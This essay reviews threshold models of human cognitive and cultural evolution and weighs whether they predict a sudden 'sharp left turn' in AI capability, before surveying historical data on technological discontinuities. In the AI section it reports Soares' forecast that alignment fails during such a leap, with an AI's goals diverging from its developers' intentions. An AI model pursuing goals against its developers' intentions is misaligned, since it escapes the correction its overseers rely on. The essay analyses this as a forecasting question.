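How accurately a child learns a grammar depends on how many grammars the child has to consider. *Computational and evolutionary aspects of language* (Nowak, Komarova and Niyogi, 2002) describes a learner who hears 100 sentences and picks a new grammar at random whenever a sentence doesn't fit the current one. A single grammar dominates the population only if there are fewer than about 30 candidates. A learner who remembered all 100 sentences could handle more candidates. Nowak and colleagues conclude that in either case children must be born with restrictions on the grammars they consider, and a small tightening of those restrictions could give a whole population a common language.

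This conclusion depends on treating all grammars as about equally hard to learn. Zuidema (2002), in *How the Poverty of the Stimulus Solves the Poverty of the Stimulus*, points out that children learn only from people who were once learners themselves, so languages can adapt to become easier for children to learn. His simulated learners store the strings they hear, look for repeated pieces and merge pieces that seem interchangeable. At first the strings are random, but a chance repetition, such as "ac" at the end of "dcac" and "bcac", lets a learner treat "ac" as a unit and use it in new strings. The next learner hears a slightly more regular language and learns it more easily.

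In Zuidema's hardest simulation, communication was poor for a long time, then suddenly improved around generation 70. The learning method and the number of sample sentences stayed the same throughout. Communication improved because the language had gradually become easier to learn. So even if archaeologists could show that complex language appeared abruptly, that would not prove that the brain had changed at that moment.

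### Culture that accumulates

Copying errors also limit how much information genes can carry. *From Quasispecies to Universal Grammar* (Nowak, 2002) explains that natural selection can maintain a genome only up to a length of roughly 1 divided by the error rate per letter. RNA viruses make about one error in 10,000 letters and have genomes about 10,000 letters long. Human cells make about one error in a billion letters, and the human genome has three billion letters.

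A similar rule applies to knowledge. Suppose a group keeps a fraction *f* of its knowledge in each generation and adds a fixed amount *c*. Its total knowledge settles at *c*/(1 − *f*), where losses equal additions. Increasing *f* by a tenth, from 0.9 to 0.99, therefore increases the total tenfold, from 10*c* to 100*c*.

But the change is slow. If *f* rose suddenly from 0.9 to 0.99, the stock would grow by only 9 per cent in the first generation and take about 70 generations, or roughly 1,700 years, to get halfway to its new level.

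Additions may also grow with the stock of knowledge, because people make new things by combining old ones. Ten inventions can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. If each generation adds a further fraction *a* of what it already knows, knowledge grows without limit once *f* + *a* exceeds 1, the critical value for self-sustaining feedback. With *a* = 0.02, a group that keeps 97 per cent of its knowledge levels off at 100*c*, while one that keeps 99 per cent goes on growing indefinitely, at a long-run rate of 1 per cent a generation. A difference of two percentage points in fidelity therefore determines whether a group's knowledge stops growing. At 1 per cent a generation, knowledge would still take about 70 generations to double, so nobody alive when the group crossed the critical value would notice.

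In 2012 the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland modelled the process in more detail, with separate rates for inventing, modifying, combining and losing cultural traits. In their model, slightly more faithful copying was enough to produce cumulative culture, while the rate of entirely new inventions made little difference. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* offers the intuition that without faithful copying, each person has to reinvent much of what others already know, and nobody has time to reinvent something as complex as open-heart surgery.

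Reaching high fidelity may be the hard part. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes simulations in which brain size and learning from others evolve together. When animals started out learning from one another, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity passed 85 per cent. When they started out learning mostly alone, which is more plausible, fidelity had to be close to 100 per cent. The simulations were deliberately biased against social learning, so they may exaggerate the barrier, but such a barrier would help explain why cumulative culture is so rare.

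Laboratory experiments support the basic mechanism. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* covers studies in which chains of volunteers passed on designs for paper aeroplanes, baskets and stone hand-axes. The designs were more likely to improve when people could teach or talk, and when groups were larger or partly connected.

### Population size and the Tasmanian case

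A group can also cross a cultural threshold by growing or shrinking. Henrich (2004) developed this idea in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas separated from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had hundreds more. Tasmanians had once made bone tools, but these became rarer after 8,000 years ago and disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

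In Henrich's model, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than their model, by a typical amount *α* that is larger for harder skills. Their results also vary, by an amount *β*, so a few lucky or inventive learners do better. The average skill changes in each generation by

−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from learning from the best, and it grows with *N* because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional. The two balance at a critical population of e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577), which is about 600 learners for a skill with *α*/*β* = 7 and about 1,700 for one with *α*/*β* = 8. If a group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000, it keeps improving at the easier skill while the harder one decays. This fits the record from Tasmania, which Henrich estimates had about 800 effective learners.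 Stone tools there improved slightly while bone tools vanished.

Critics question both the history and the model. Some archaeologists argue that Tasmanians gave up certain tools because their environment no longer required them. Henrich replies that the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, whose environment was similar but colder, kept bows, nets and bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps to make. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. The fish bones that disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago are also disputed, because they may have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich's argument doesn't depend on fishing, but one island isn't enough evidence to confirm or refute it.

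The model's assumptions have drawn more general criticism. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size matters much less under a different definition of complexity, proposed by the economist Herbert Simon. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and others argued that models like Henrich's link population to culture only under implausible conditions, and that the models' predictions conflict with archaeological and ethnographic evidence.

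Surveys of real societies give mixed results. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more tools, and more complex ones. But a later review by Collard and others, quoted in *Expanding the causal menu*, concluded that more than two thirds of such tests did not support the hypothesis. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicted tool complexity better than population density did. Since our ancestors were hunter-gatherers, this counts against population size as the main cause of early cultural change, but it doesn't affect the argument about copying fidelity.

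Even in Henrich's model, population size has a gentle effect. Each generation's progress depends on the logarithm of population size, so doubling the population adds the same amount whether the group has a hundred members or a million. Progress turns into decline below the critical size, but close to that size both are slow. Population size could have a larger effect when people combine inventions. In the model from *Greater than the sum of its parts*, small changes in population have disproportionate effects on the number of cultural traits, and some new combinations let the land support more people, who then invent more.

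### A larger capacity for information

The psychologists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argued in 2024 that evolution increased the overall amount of information the human brain can process and share among memory, attention and learning, and that human intelligence needs no special new faculty. They argue that a difference in degree can produce differences in kind. They also argue that experiments that seem to reveal a uniquely human faculty, such as one for grammar or number, usually fail to separate it from this general difference in capacity.

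A small increase in working memory could let a mind learn to solve a whole class of problems that were previously beyond it. To see that a password is like a key, for example, a mind has to consider four things at once: the password, the account, the key and the lock. A mind with room for only three would fail at every analogy of this form, however long it practised, but with room for one more it could learn them all. Similarly, a listener who hears "if" must remember it until the matching "then" arrives. Each further "if" inside the sentence takes up more memory, so a slightly larger memory would let the listener follow one more nested "if".

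On this account, capacity grows smoothly, but many abilities appear only once capacity passes a threshold. Different tasks need different amounts of capacity, so the abilities should appear one after another. They would appear together only if many tasks happened to need about the same amount.

The theory fits the neuron counts in the previous section. It less easily explains why some people with very small brains still acquire language, although the number of neurons is at best a rough measure of capacity. The theory will be hard to test until researchers can measure capacity in different species without relying on the tasks the theory is supposed to explain.

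Archaeology provides indirect evidence about whether writing required a better brain. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* measures the entropy of sequences of marks made by some of the first hunter-gatherers in Central Europe. Entropy is higher when the next sign is harder to predict, and it limits how much the signs could express without ambiguity. The sequences had about the same information capacity as the earliest forerunner of cuneiform writing, and clearly less than its later stages. If people had this capacity more than 30,000 years before writing, then better brains were not needed to develop writing later. But people with modern brains made these marks, so the marks can't show how the capacity first grew.

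### Universality

Deutsch makes the boldest claim of the four. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes a "jump to universality", in which a gradually improving system suddenly becomes able to do everything of a certain kind. Number notation is one of his examples. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers. Making a digit's value depend on its position is a small change in the rules, perhaps made only for convenience, but it allows people to write every whole number with just ten digits.

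Computing provides a more exact case. Nowak, Komarova and Niyogi describe a series of increasingly powerful machines that recognise patterns. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can't check whether a string of 0s is followed by an equal number of 1s if there is no limit on the string's length. Adding a stack, a memory that gives access only to the item on top, lets the machine do this. With two stacks, it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. A third stack wouldn't let it compute anything more.

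Deutsch believes that human thought passed a similar threshold. He argues that people can create and understand any explanation that any being could. Superior minds, he says, could differ from ours only in speed and memory, which tools can extend. He also holds that universality requires a digital system, one built from distinct symbols, because small errors would otherwise accumulate without limit. Plotkin and Nowak use the same distinction in their work on signals, where they describe the move from calls to words as a change from analogue to digital communication.

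The examples from numbers and computing are well established, but extending them to explanations is much less certain. Mathematicians can define exactly what it means to write any number or run any program, but nobody has an equally exact definition of "any explanation". A mind that can represent an explanation may also be unable to find it, just as a 1950 computer with unlimited memory could have run any modern program, but its owners did not have those programs. Real brains also have finite memories, so strict universality is an idealisation, like a perfectly sharp phase transition in physics. Deutsch does not identify the change in the brain that caused the jump, so his claim is difficult to check against fossils or genes.

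### Which mechanisms predict a jump?

Only the coherence threshold produces a true jump in a quantity that could in principle be measured, the share of a population that speaks one grammar. Universality also implies a jump, but in what a mind could represent with unlimited time and memory. People's use of the ability would grow gradually, just as positional numerals took centuries to replace Roman ones in Europe.

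The other mechanisms predict steep but smooth rises. Longer words multiply the vocabulary step by step, the advantage of grammar is zero at its threshold and grows from there, and greater capacity brings abilities one at a time. Cumulative culture has the clearest critical value and the best experimental support, but its models predict slow growth for many generations after a group passes that value. Slow growth is easier to reconcile with the African archaeological record, in which innovations appeared and vanished for over 200,000 years before they began to build on one another.

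## Does the human case carry over to AI?

The rise of humans is the only known case of a process producing general intelligence, so people who forecast AI often reason from it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Small changes to the brain turned an ape into a human within a few million years.
2. Those changes brought an enormous gain in ability.
3. AI developers are searching through a similar range of designs for minds.
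4. So a small change to an AI system may also bring an enormous gain.

Few people deny that digital minds could make a leap in intelligence like the human one, but there is disagreement about how likely it is. The likelihood depends on what caused the human leap and whether the same cause is at work in AI development.

### The argument at its strongest

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online how suddenly AI would overtake humans. Hanson reasoned from economic history and Yudkowsky from the design of minds. Yudkowsky later set out his case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argues that better minds are worth more than extra ones, because no number of chimpanzees could match the intellectual output of one human. The human brain has around four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but he attributes most of the difference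 in ability to better cognitive algorithms, the procedures by which a brain thinks. He argues that if size alone were enough, evolution would have needed much less time to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative with an ape-sized brain, to us. Nobody can hire a researcher with a brain three times larger, but AI developers can change the size, speed and design of their systems.

Nate Soares gave the predicted leap its best-known name, the "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that AI systems will at some point start to work very well in fields far beyond their training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. The systems may not need training in those fields, since humans reached the Moon even though evolution never selected them for rocket engineering. He doesn't think an AI has to redesign itself before the leap, because humans surpassed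 the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. Soares expects alignment, the match between a system's goals and its developers' intentions, to fail at the same time. He compares this to people inventing contraception once they knew enough, although natural selection had favoured those who had more children.

Soares supports this with measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, on which humans broke sharply with the past. But people had modern brains for well over 100,000 years before anyone flew, in the 1780s. These measures rose sharply because people had accumulated knowledge, while their brains hardly changed. They show that a mind can reach far beyond the tasks that shaped it, but not that it will do so quickly.

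The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the most specific version of this argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that the brain's learning method must be fairly simple, because its instructions fit into a small genome. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm. Humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to that design. He infers that there is a learning method far more powerful than today's language models, which nobody has found yet.

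Byrnes expects the leap to come soon after someone develops a brain-like AI system. Language models quickly become useful because they begin by imitating human text. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, so most of the research would go into making it useful at all. From there, he guesses, superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans in nearly every field) would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most two calendar years. Something like one gaming graphics card might provide enough computing power. He concedes that valuable inventions which people could have made much earlier are rare, but gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases.

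One reader of the essay objects that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, and still took many years of research. Developers might also combine a new method with language models, which would smooth the transition. Byrnes answers a similar objection by asking what bottleneck could let the new method show real promise and then hold it back through hundreds of person-years of work. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects gradual progress. But his figures are guesses about a method nobody has seen, and the existence of the brain doesn't tell us how long an engineered equivalent would take to perfect.

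### Better brains or better culture?

The change to the brain may have been less simple than the argument suggests. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky himself guesses that humans pulled ahead through a series of improvements, each leading to the next. Modelling other minds might have improved people's models of their own minds, which supported recursion, then language, then politics and a contest of wits. This fits the calculation by de Boer and colleagues, which favoured a moderate number of medium-sized steps over one large mutation.

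Yudkowsky makes a more modest claim in a later written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He argues that natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes, so if humans gained abilities in so many fields at once, there must be some way to get them all by adding a few genes to an ape.

It is also unclear whether the enormous gain came from better individual brains. AI Impacts suggests that humans may owe their success to superior group intelligence, made possible by innovations such as language. A person who grew up without other people's knowledge would invent very little. If most of the gain came from sharing knowledge, giving an AI a somewhat better "brain" would not produce a similar gain.

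In an exchange from the 2008 debate, *How is this not a surface analogy?*, Hanson points out that humans copy one another's innovations, which limits the lead of whoever has them first. He asks what would prevent the same from happening with future innovations. AI companies can hire one another's staff and read one another's papers, whereas chimpanzees could not copy the human brain. Yudkowsky replies that ordinary economic innovation is the wrong comparison, because an AI would be rewriting its own mind. If Hanson is right, a leap could still occur, but it would be less likely to leave one developer far ahead.

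Hanson also counts the arrival of humans, like farming and industry, as one of the rare times when growth switched to a faster rate. In a post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson expects the next such transition to change the growth rate rather than abilities directly. On that reading, the human case is a precedent for faster growth rather than a sudden gain in ability.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope traces the human leap to culture, which eased a bottleneck that AI development lacks. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns dies with it. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) compares the speed of learning in brains with the speed of evolution. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of that learning, knowledge will advance about 100,000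 times faster than genes. The comparison is crude, since nobody knows how much learning one brain update represents relative to one generation of selection, but the gap is so large that the exact figures matter little.

AI developers have no comparable reserve to release. To copy evolution, they would have to train millions of small models, delete each one and keep only a slight adjustment to the training recipe. Instead, they put most of their computing power into training one large model, and language models start with what people have already written down. Pope still thinks AI progress could become very fast if AI does AI research or gathers its own training data. But these mechanisms differ from the one behind the human transition, and he expects both to be less abrupt.

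Jan Kulveit disputes the biology in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* (2023). Animals already pass on some of what they learn or make, through teaching, imitation and altered surroundings such as beaver dams. About a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex are "mirror neurons", which fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another do the same thing. Kulveit regards these as equipment for copying on a large scale, so he doubts that evolution had failed to exploit a huge gain from copying. Monkeys imitate rather little, which weakens this example but not his wider point that animals were passing things on to the next generation long before humans existed.

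Kulveit suggests that the pivotal event may have been culture crossing its critical value, so that ideas spread faster than they died out and began to evolve in their own right. He also imagines a world in which anyone who repeats one particular string of 128 bits gains a 50 per cent advantage in fitness. Our ancestors could have had ample capacity to pass on such a string before anyone stumbled on it. If language or some other cultural invention worked like this, the transition depended on a discovery that nobody could have predicted from trends in brain size or learning. AI might have similar discoveries ahead of it.

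Byrnes adds that Pope has explained only part of cultural progress. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he divides this progress into generating and transmitting ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them without limit. Language models, like humans, can take in ideas in bulk. But when a scientist finds a mistake, they stop believing it and the next textbook leaves it out, so later scientists start from a better position. Byrnes wrote that publicly available models could not yet do this to any significant degree, because what they worked out in one conversation did not carry over to the next.

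Pope's conclusion depends on knowing what caused the human leap, and the competing explanations in the previous section show that nobody does. Kulveit is therefore right that the human case can't be dismissed. But the same ignorance weakens the argument for a sharp left turn, which also depends on a particular account of what caused the leap.

### What was evolution selecting for?

Paul Christiano objects to the third premise, that AI developers search in a similar way to evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as having succeeded Hanson as the leading defender of gradual progress. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution did not select for that ability. Selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and reproduced in forests, and skill at accumulating culture made little difference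 to that.

Suppose a gene makes its owner a patient teacher. Over a thousand years it might give the whole group much better tools. But during the teacher's life it mostly takes up time, and many of the pupils who benefit don't carry the gene, so selection barely favours it. Simple changes that would greatly improve a species' technology could therefore go unused for millions of years. If circumstances then changed so that selection did favour them, technology could improve very quickly, even though reproductive success, which is what evolution selects for, was changing smoothly.

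Christiano expects AI developers to make such easy improvements early, because they aim at usefulness from the start, and he therefore expects usefulness to grow more gradually. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, he expects someone to build a slightly worse one, which will already have transformed the world. AI Impacts makes the same objection and adds that if evolution had been selecting for human-like success, it could have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat worse.

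In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the researcher Richard Ngo splits Christiano's argument into two claims. The first, which he considers 50 per cent likely, is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second, which he considers 30 per cent likely, is that AI developers will continually pursue all the simple, powerful changes to their systems.

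Ngo doubts the claim about animals because culture may not have been much use to them until their other skills improved. Its value would then rise steeply once copying became more accurate, as in the models of cumulative culture, regardless of what evolution was selecting for. Something similar could happen with AI. Ngo thinks this explanation is about as likely as Christiano's.

His doubts about developers have more to do with how people build AI. Researchers can overlook a good idea for years, as they did with neural networks after the critical book *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969. An idea found late may also have a larger effect, because developers can immediately apply it with far more computing power. Developers also don't directly choose a neural network's abilities. They train it on something they can measure, such as predicting text, and hope that more general skills follow. In this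 respect they resemble evolution, which also wasn't selecting directly for general skills.

A reply to Ngo's essay argues that overlooked ideas don't affect Christiano's argument, which requires only that developers search for something different from what evolution did, not that they search better. Evolution favoured whatever helped an animal reproduce in the short term, and culture did little to help with that. Developers favour usefulness, which culture improves. The reply defends the explanation for chimpanzees well, but it doesn't answer Ngo's point that developers often train on a substitute for usefulness.

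Yudkowsky's main reply is that small differences in design often make large differences in results. In the 2021 debate, he says that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's "technology" but don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also doubts that any forerunner of Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. He accepts that generality should develop somewhat differently when developers aim for it. But he calls Christiano's argument an argument from ignorance, because Christiano gives a reason why AI might differ from evolution and then assumes that the difference will make progress smooth.

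Yudkowsky's examples show that having 95 per cent of the ideas doesn't always bring a good share of the impact, but they don't show that the same will be true of AI. Language models have become widely useful while still falling short of people at some kinds of work, as Christiano's argument would predict. That is evidence about the methods developers have used so far, so it counts less against Byrnes, who expects the leap to come from a different method.

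### Can the same gain happen twice?

Even if better brains did produce the human leap, it may be impossible to repeat. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the difference between humans and chimpanzees in understanding and technology is a step from zero to one. A mind that already has symbolic language cannot repeat the gain that came from first acquiring it. If Deutsch's claim about universality is correct, it would also mean that an AI could not be to us what we are to chimpanzees.

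Yudkowsky replies that every gain is a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new inventions keep coming. He accepts that our ancestors crossed important thresholds but finds it implausible that a species as young as ours has crossed all of them. He points out that humans still can't extend their minds onto new hardware, rewrite the code their minds run on, or carry out a very long chain of reasoning without error. He concedes that growth records are little help in settling whether such thresholds lie ahead.

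The reply refutes the claim that no further leap is possible, but it doesn't show that any item on the list would bring a gain comparable to that from language. The benefit of a new ability depends on what else the mind can do. Computers, for example, have long been able to carry out billions of steps without error, which made them far better than people at arithmetic but didn't give them general intelligence.

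### How wide is the human range?

All humans share one brain design, so the best and worst human performers might be close together on the scale of possible minds. If so, an AI that caught up with a weak human would soon pass the strongest. Even if the AI had improved at a steady rate, people would see a sudden change from useless to superhuman, which would be a threshold effect.

AI Impacts finds this unconvincing. Human skill varies so much that there is no single point at which a machine matches "humans", and the gap between person and machine differs from task to task. AI Impacts would reconsider if someone showed that the human range was very narrow in some important kind of ability.

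In the best-known games, programs took decades to go from beginner level to top human level. Chess programs played like beginners in the late 1950s, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. On the Elo scale of chess strength, beginners rate roughly 1,000 and champions roughly 2,800, so programs gained an average of about 45 points a year. Go programs took more than thirty years to progress from beginner level to beating a leading professional, which AlphaGo did against Lee Sedol in 2016. However, the last stage was abrupt. Yudkowsky notes in the debate with Christiano that AlphaGo broke the earlier trend although it contained little new technology.

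A single system can cross the range of human ability much faster than a whole field does. In 2017, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and went from random moves to beating the best existing chess program in about four hours of training. Byrnes uses it as a model for brain-like AI, since reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work and going far beyond it took very little more. But AlphaZero's developers drew on decades of research, and machines had been beating chess champions for twenty years. If Byrnes is right, no slightly weaker version would already be in use when the first brain-like systems crossed the human range, so the speed of a training run would matter much more.

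In 2021 language models still got many primary-school maths word problems wrong. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, by solving five of the six problems. Language models covered that part of the human range in about four years, whereas chess programs took four decades to get from beginner to champion.

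Progress in mathematics may have been unusually fast because computers can check many answers and proofs, which gives a model a reliable signal to learn from. Byrnes points out that law, military strategy and running a business have no such checker. His test of general intelligence in *Foom & Doom 1* is whether an AI can found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of revenue a year without human help.

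### What the analogy can support

The human case shows that a leap in intelligence is possible. Natural selection, which has no foresight, turned an ape into a species that visited the Moon, and it did so without replacing the basic plan of the primate brain. None of the objections rules out a similar leap in a digital mind.

A remark by Christiano, which Yudkowsky quotes in the 2021 debate, leads to a way of calculating how much the human case should raise anyone's estimate of a leap in AI. If minds are "lumpy", meaning that small improvements in design tend to bring huge gains even when developers aim for steady progress, we would expect the human leap. If minds are not lumpy, the leap could still have happened for reasons peculiar to evolution, such as the fact that evolution did not select for technological ability. Let *p* be the probability of a human-like leap if minds are not lumpy.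 Learning that the leap occurred then multiplies the odds that minds are lumpy by at most 1/*p*.

| Value of *p* | Odds multiplied by at most | A 20% estimate rises to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 71% |

The starting figure of 20 per cent is only an illustration. If Ngo's 50 per cent for the claim about animals is a rough guide to *p*, the human case at most doubles the odds. Pope's explanation raises *p*, because it gives another way the leap could have happened without lumpy minds. Yudkowsky would set *p* much lower, because he thinks Christiano has not shown how smooth returns to better design could produce the gap between chimpanzees and humans. The evidence covered so far doesn't justify a value as low as 0.1, since the lack of selection for technology and the accumulation of culture are both plausible causes of the leap. The human case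 is therefore weak evidence about the likelihood of a leap in AI.

The human case is even less useful for predicting how fast a phase change in AI would be. The human transition may have lasted two million years, or about 100,000 generations, and nobody knows whether a generation of apes corresponds to a step of training, a new model or a year of research.

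## How often do technologies jump?

The human leap happened only once, so we can't use it to estimate how common leaps are. The history of technology has many more cases to check, with dates and figures. If technologies rarely leap far ahead of their trends, anyone who expects AI to do so needs a reason to think it is an exception.

### How AI Impacts searched for jumps

AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020). The researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched online images for steep graphs. They then looked for measures with enough historical data, such as the longest bridge span or the weight of cotton one worker could clean in a day, which left 38 trends in 21 areas. For each new data point, they calculated how many years ahead of the previous trend the gain came,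 usually treating that trend as a straight line or an exponential curve.

Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had at least one of more than a hundred years. There were 88 jumps, 39 of them over a hundred years, but many came from sparse or erratic data. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a hundred years that the researchers judged a clear break from the earlier trend. These events affected 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent.

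How far a technology jumps ahead of its past trend can depend on the curve used to model that trend. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But ship sizes had been rising faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that accounts for this.

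AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are, because its researchers went looking for them. On average, a trend had one large, clear jump per thousand years, which suggests a chance of about 1 per cent in any decade. But 1.4 per cent of new data points were large, clear jumps. At that rate, a field that sets five records a year would have about a 50 per cent chance of at least one such jump in a decade. The second estimate is probably far too high for AI, since the historical records were often many years apart and a century's worth of progress is much less likely between two models released months apart.

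### Bombs, superconductors and aeroplanes

Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 years under other assumptions about the trend. AI Impacts explains the jump by the enormous gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei, rather than by a threshold effect from the minimum mass of material that a nuclear chain reaction needs.

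The early bombs were also very expensive to build, at about $16,800 (in 2014 prices) for each ton of TNT they could replace, or about $111,000 including development. In 1920 TNT cost about $10,500 a ton, and ammonium nitrate about $5,600 for the same energy. The comparison is rough, because the conventional prices cover only the explosive material and not the rest of the bomb, but it shows no sudden gain in explosive power per dollar. Nuclear bombs may have been cheaper to deliver, though. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, notes that a nuclear attack needs one plane where a conventional one needs many.

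Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Between 1911 and 1985, the highest known limit rose from about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) to less than 30, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out going much higher. In 1986 physicists found a ceramic that worked at 35 kelvin, and in 1987 a related one that worked at 93. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts the second discovery as a jump of 140 years, because the extra 58 degrees would have taken about that long at the old rate of 0.41 kelvin a year.

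The temperature record for superconductors passed 130 kelvin by 1993. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*, the record for materials that need no extreme pressure then stood for more than 30 years, so the burst of progress for these materials lasted less than a decade. AI Impacts gives a rate of 5.7 kelvin a year after the jump, but its data run to 2015 and include hydrogen sulphide, which superconducts at high temperatures only under enormous pressure.

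The speed of crossing the Atlantic jumped for a different reason. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight in about 16 hours, around four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Measured as the speed of carrying a military load across the ocean, this was a jump of 351 years. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. *Discontinuous progress in history*, a summary by the project's lead author, Grace (2020), estimates that if the Wright brothers' first plane had had the range, its speed of 30 miles an hour would have put it only about six years ahead of the ships.

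This is a threshold effect, and Grace thinks a similar one, from the first intercontinental missile, was predictable. In 1957, that missile cut the time a weapon took to travel between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Anyone tracking the speed of rockets could have seen that they were improving faster than planes, and that a rocket able to cross an ocean would have to travel far faster than any plane.

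### Which measures jump?

Most jumps occurred in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship. Measures of how well a product did its main job changed much more smoothly.

| Type of measure | Trends examined | With a jump over 10 years | With a jump over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature, such as brightness of a light source | 8 | 4 | 3 |
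| Product performance, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Six performance trends are too few to settle the matter, but some of the feature jumps clearly had little practical importance. Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 42 kilometres into the air, a jump of 227 years' progress in altitude. Its shells carried little explosive and couldn't reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that armies could have built such a gun earlier but had no use for one. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years.

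Jumps also tended to come with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one such change, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, at least for a while.

For almost any invention, you can find one measure that jumped and another that did not. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, advanced the speed of sending 140 characters by 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. But it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

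Gaps in the data can create false jumps. Two eighteenth-century cotton gins look like jumps of more than a thousand years of progress each, but AI Impacts thinks it may not know about the machines that came before them. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, a 2016 paper, concluded for this reason that nobody had yet shown a statistically reliable jump in performance. AI Impacts uses its "robust" label to address the same problem, but the label rests on a researcher's judgement rather than a statistical test.

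The method can also miss abrupt changes. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) recounts that in 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied 14 technologies and found that performance tended to rise in steps, with long periods of little improvement in between. AI Impacts would not count many such steps, because a measure that stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress in a day has only caught up with its trend. AI Impacts also excludes measures that start from zero, which leaves out cases such as the first human flight.

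Some changes are sudden only for people who weren't watching. One reader of a later survey objected that, with enough archival work, a historian can make almost any development look continuous, and asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the perspective of the Aztecs. This doesn't undermine the data on how inventors make progress, but it means that progress that looks smooth on a graph can still come as a sudden shock to other people.

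### A wider and rougher survey

That later survey is *a prior for technological discontinuities*, in which the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried not to choose cases because they looked abrupt. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology and judged for himself, mostly from their Wikipedia entries, whether each had jumped. He decided that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big (24 per cent of the list), including those in aviation, radar and printing.

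Sempere's and AI Impacts' rates are not directly comparable. AI Impacts started with suspected jumps, kept those with usable data, and found a large, clear jump in 32 per cent of the trends. Sempere started with technologies in general, and 12 of them (24 per cent) seemed to contain a big jump, though he did not measure it. He guesses that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' tests, which would make his rate 8 per cent.

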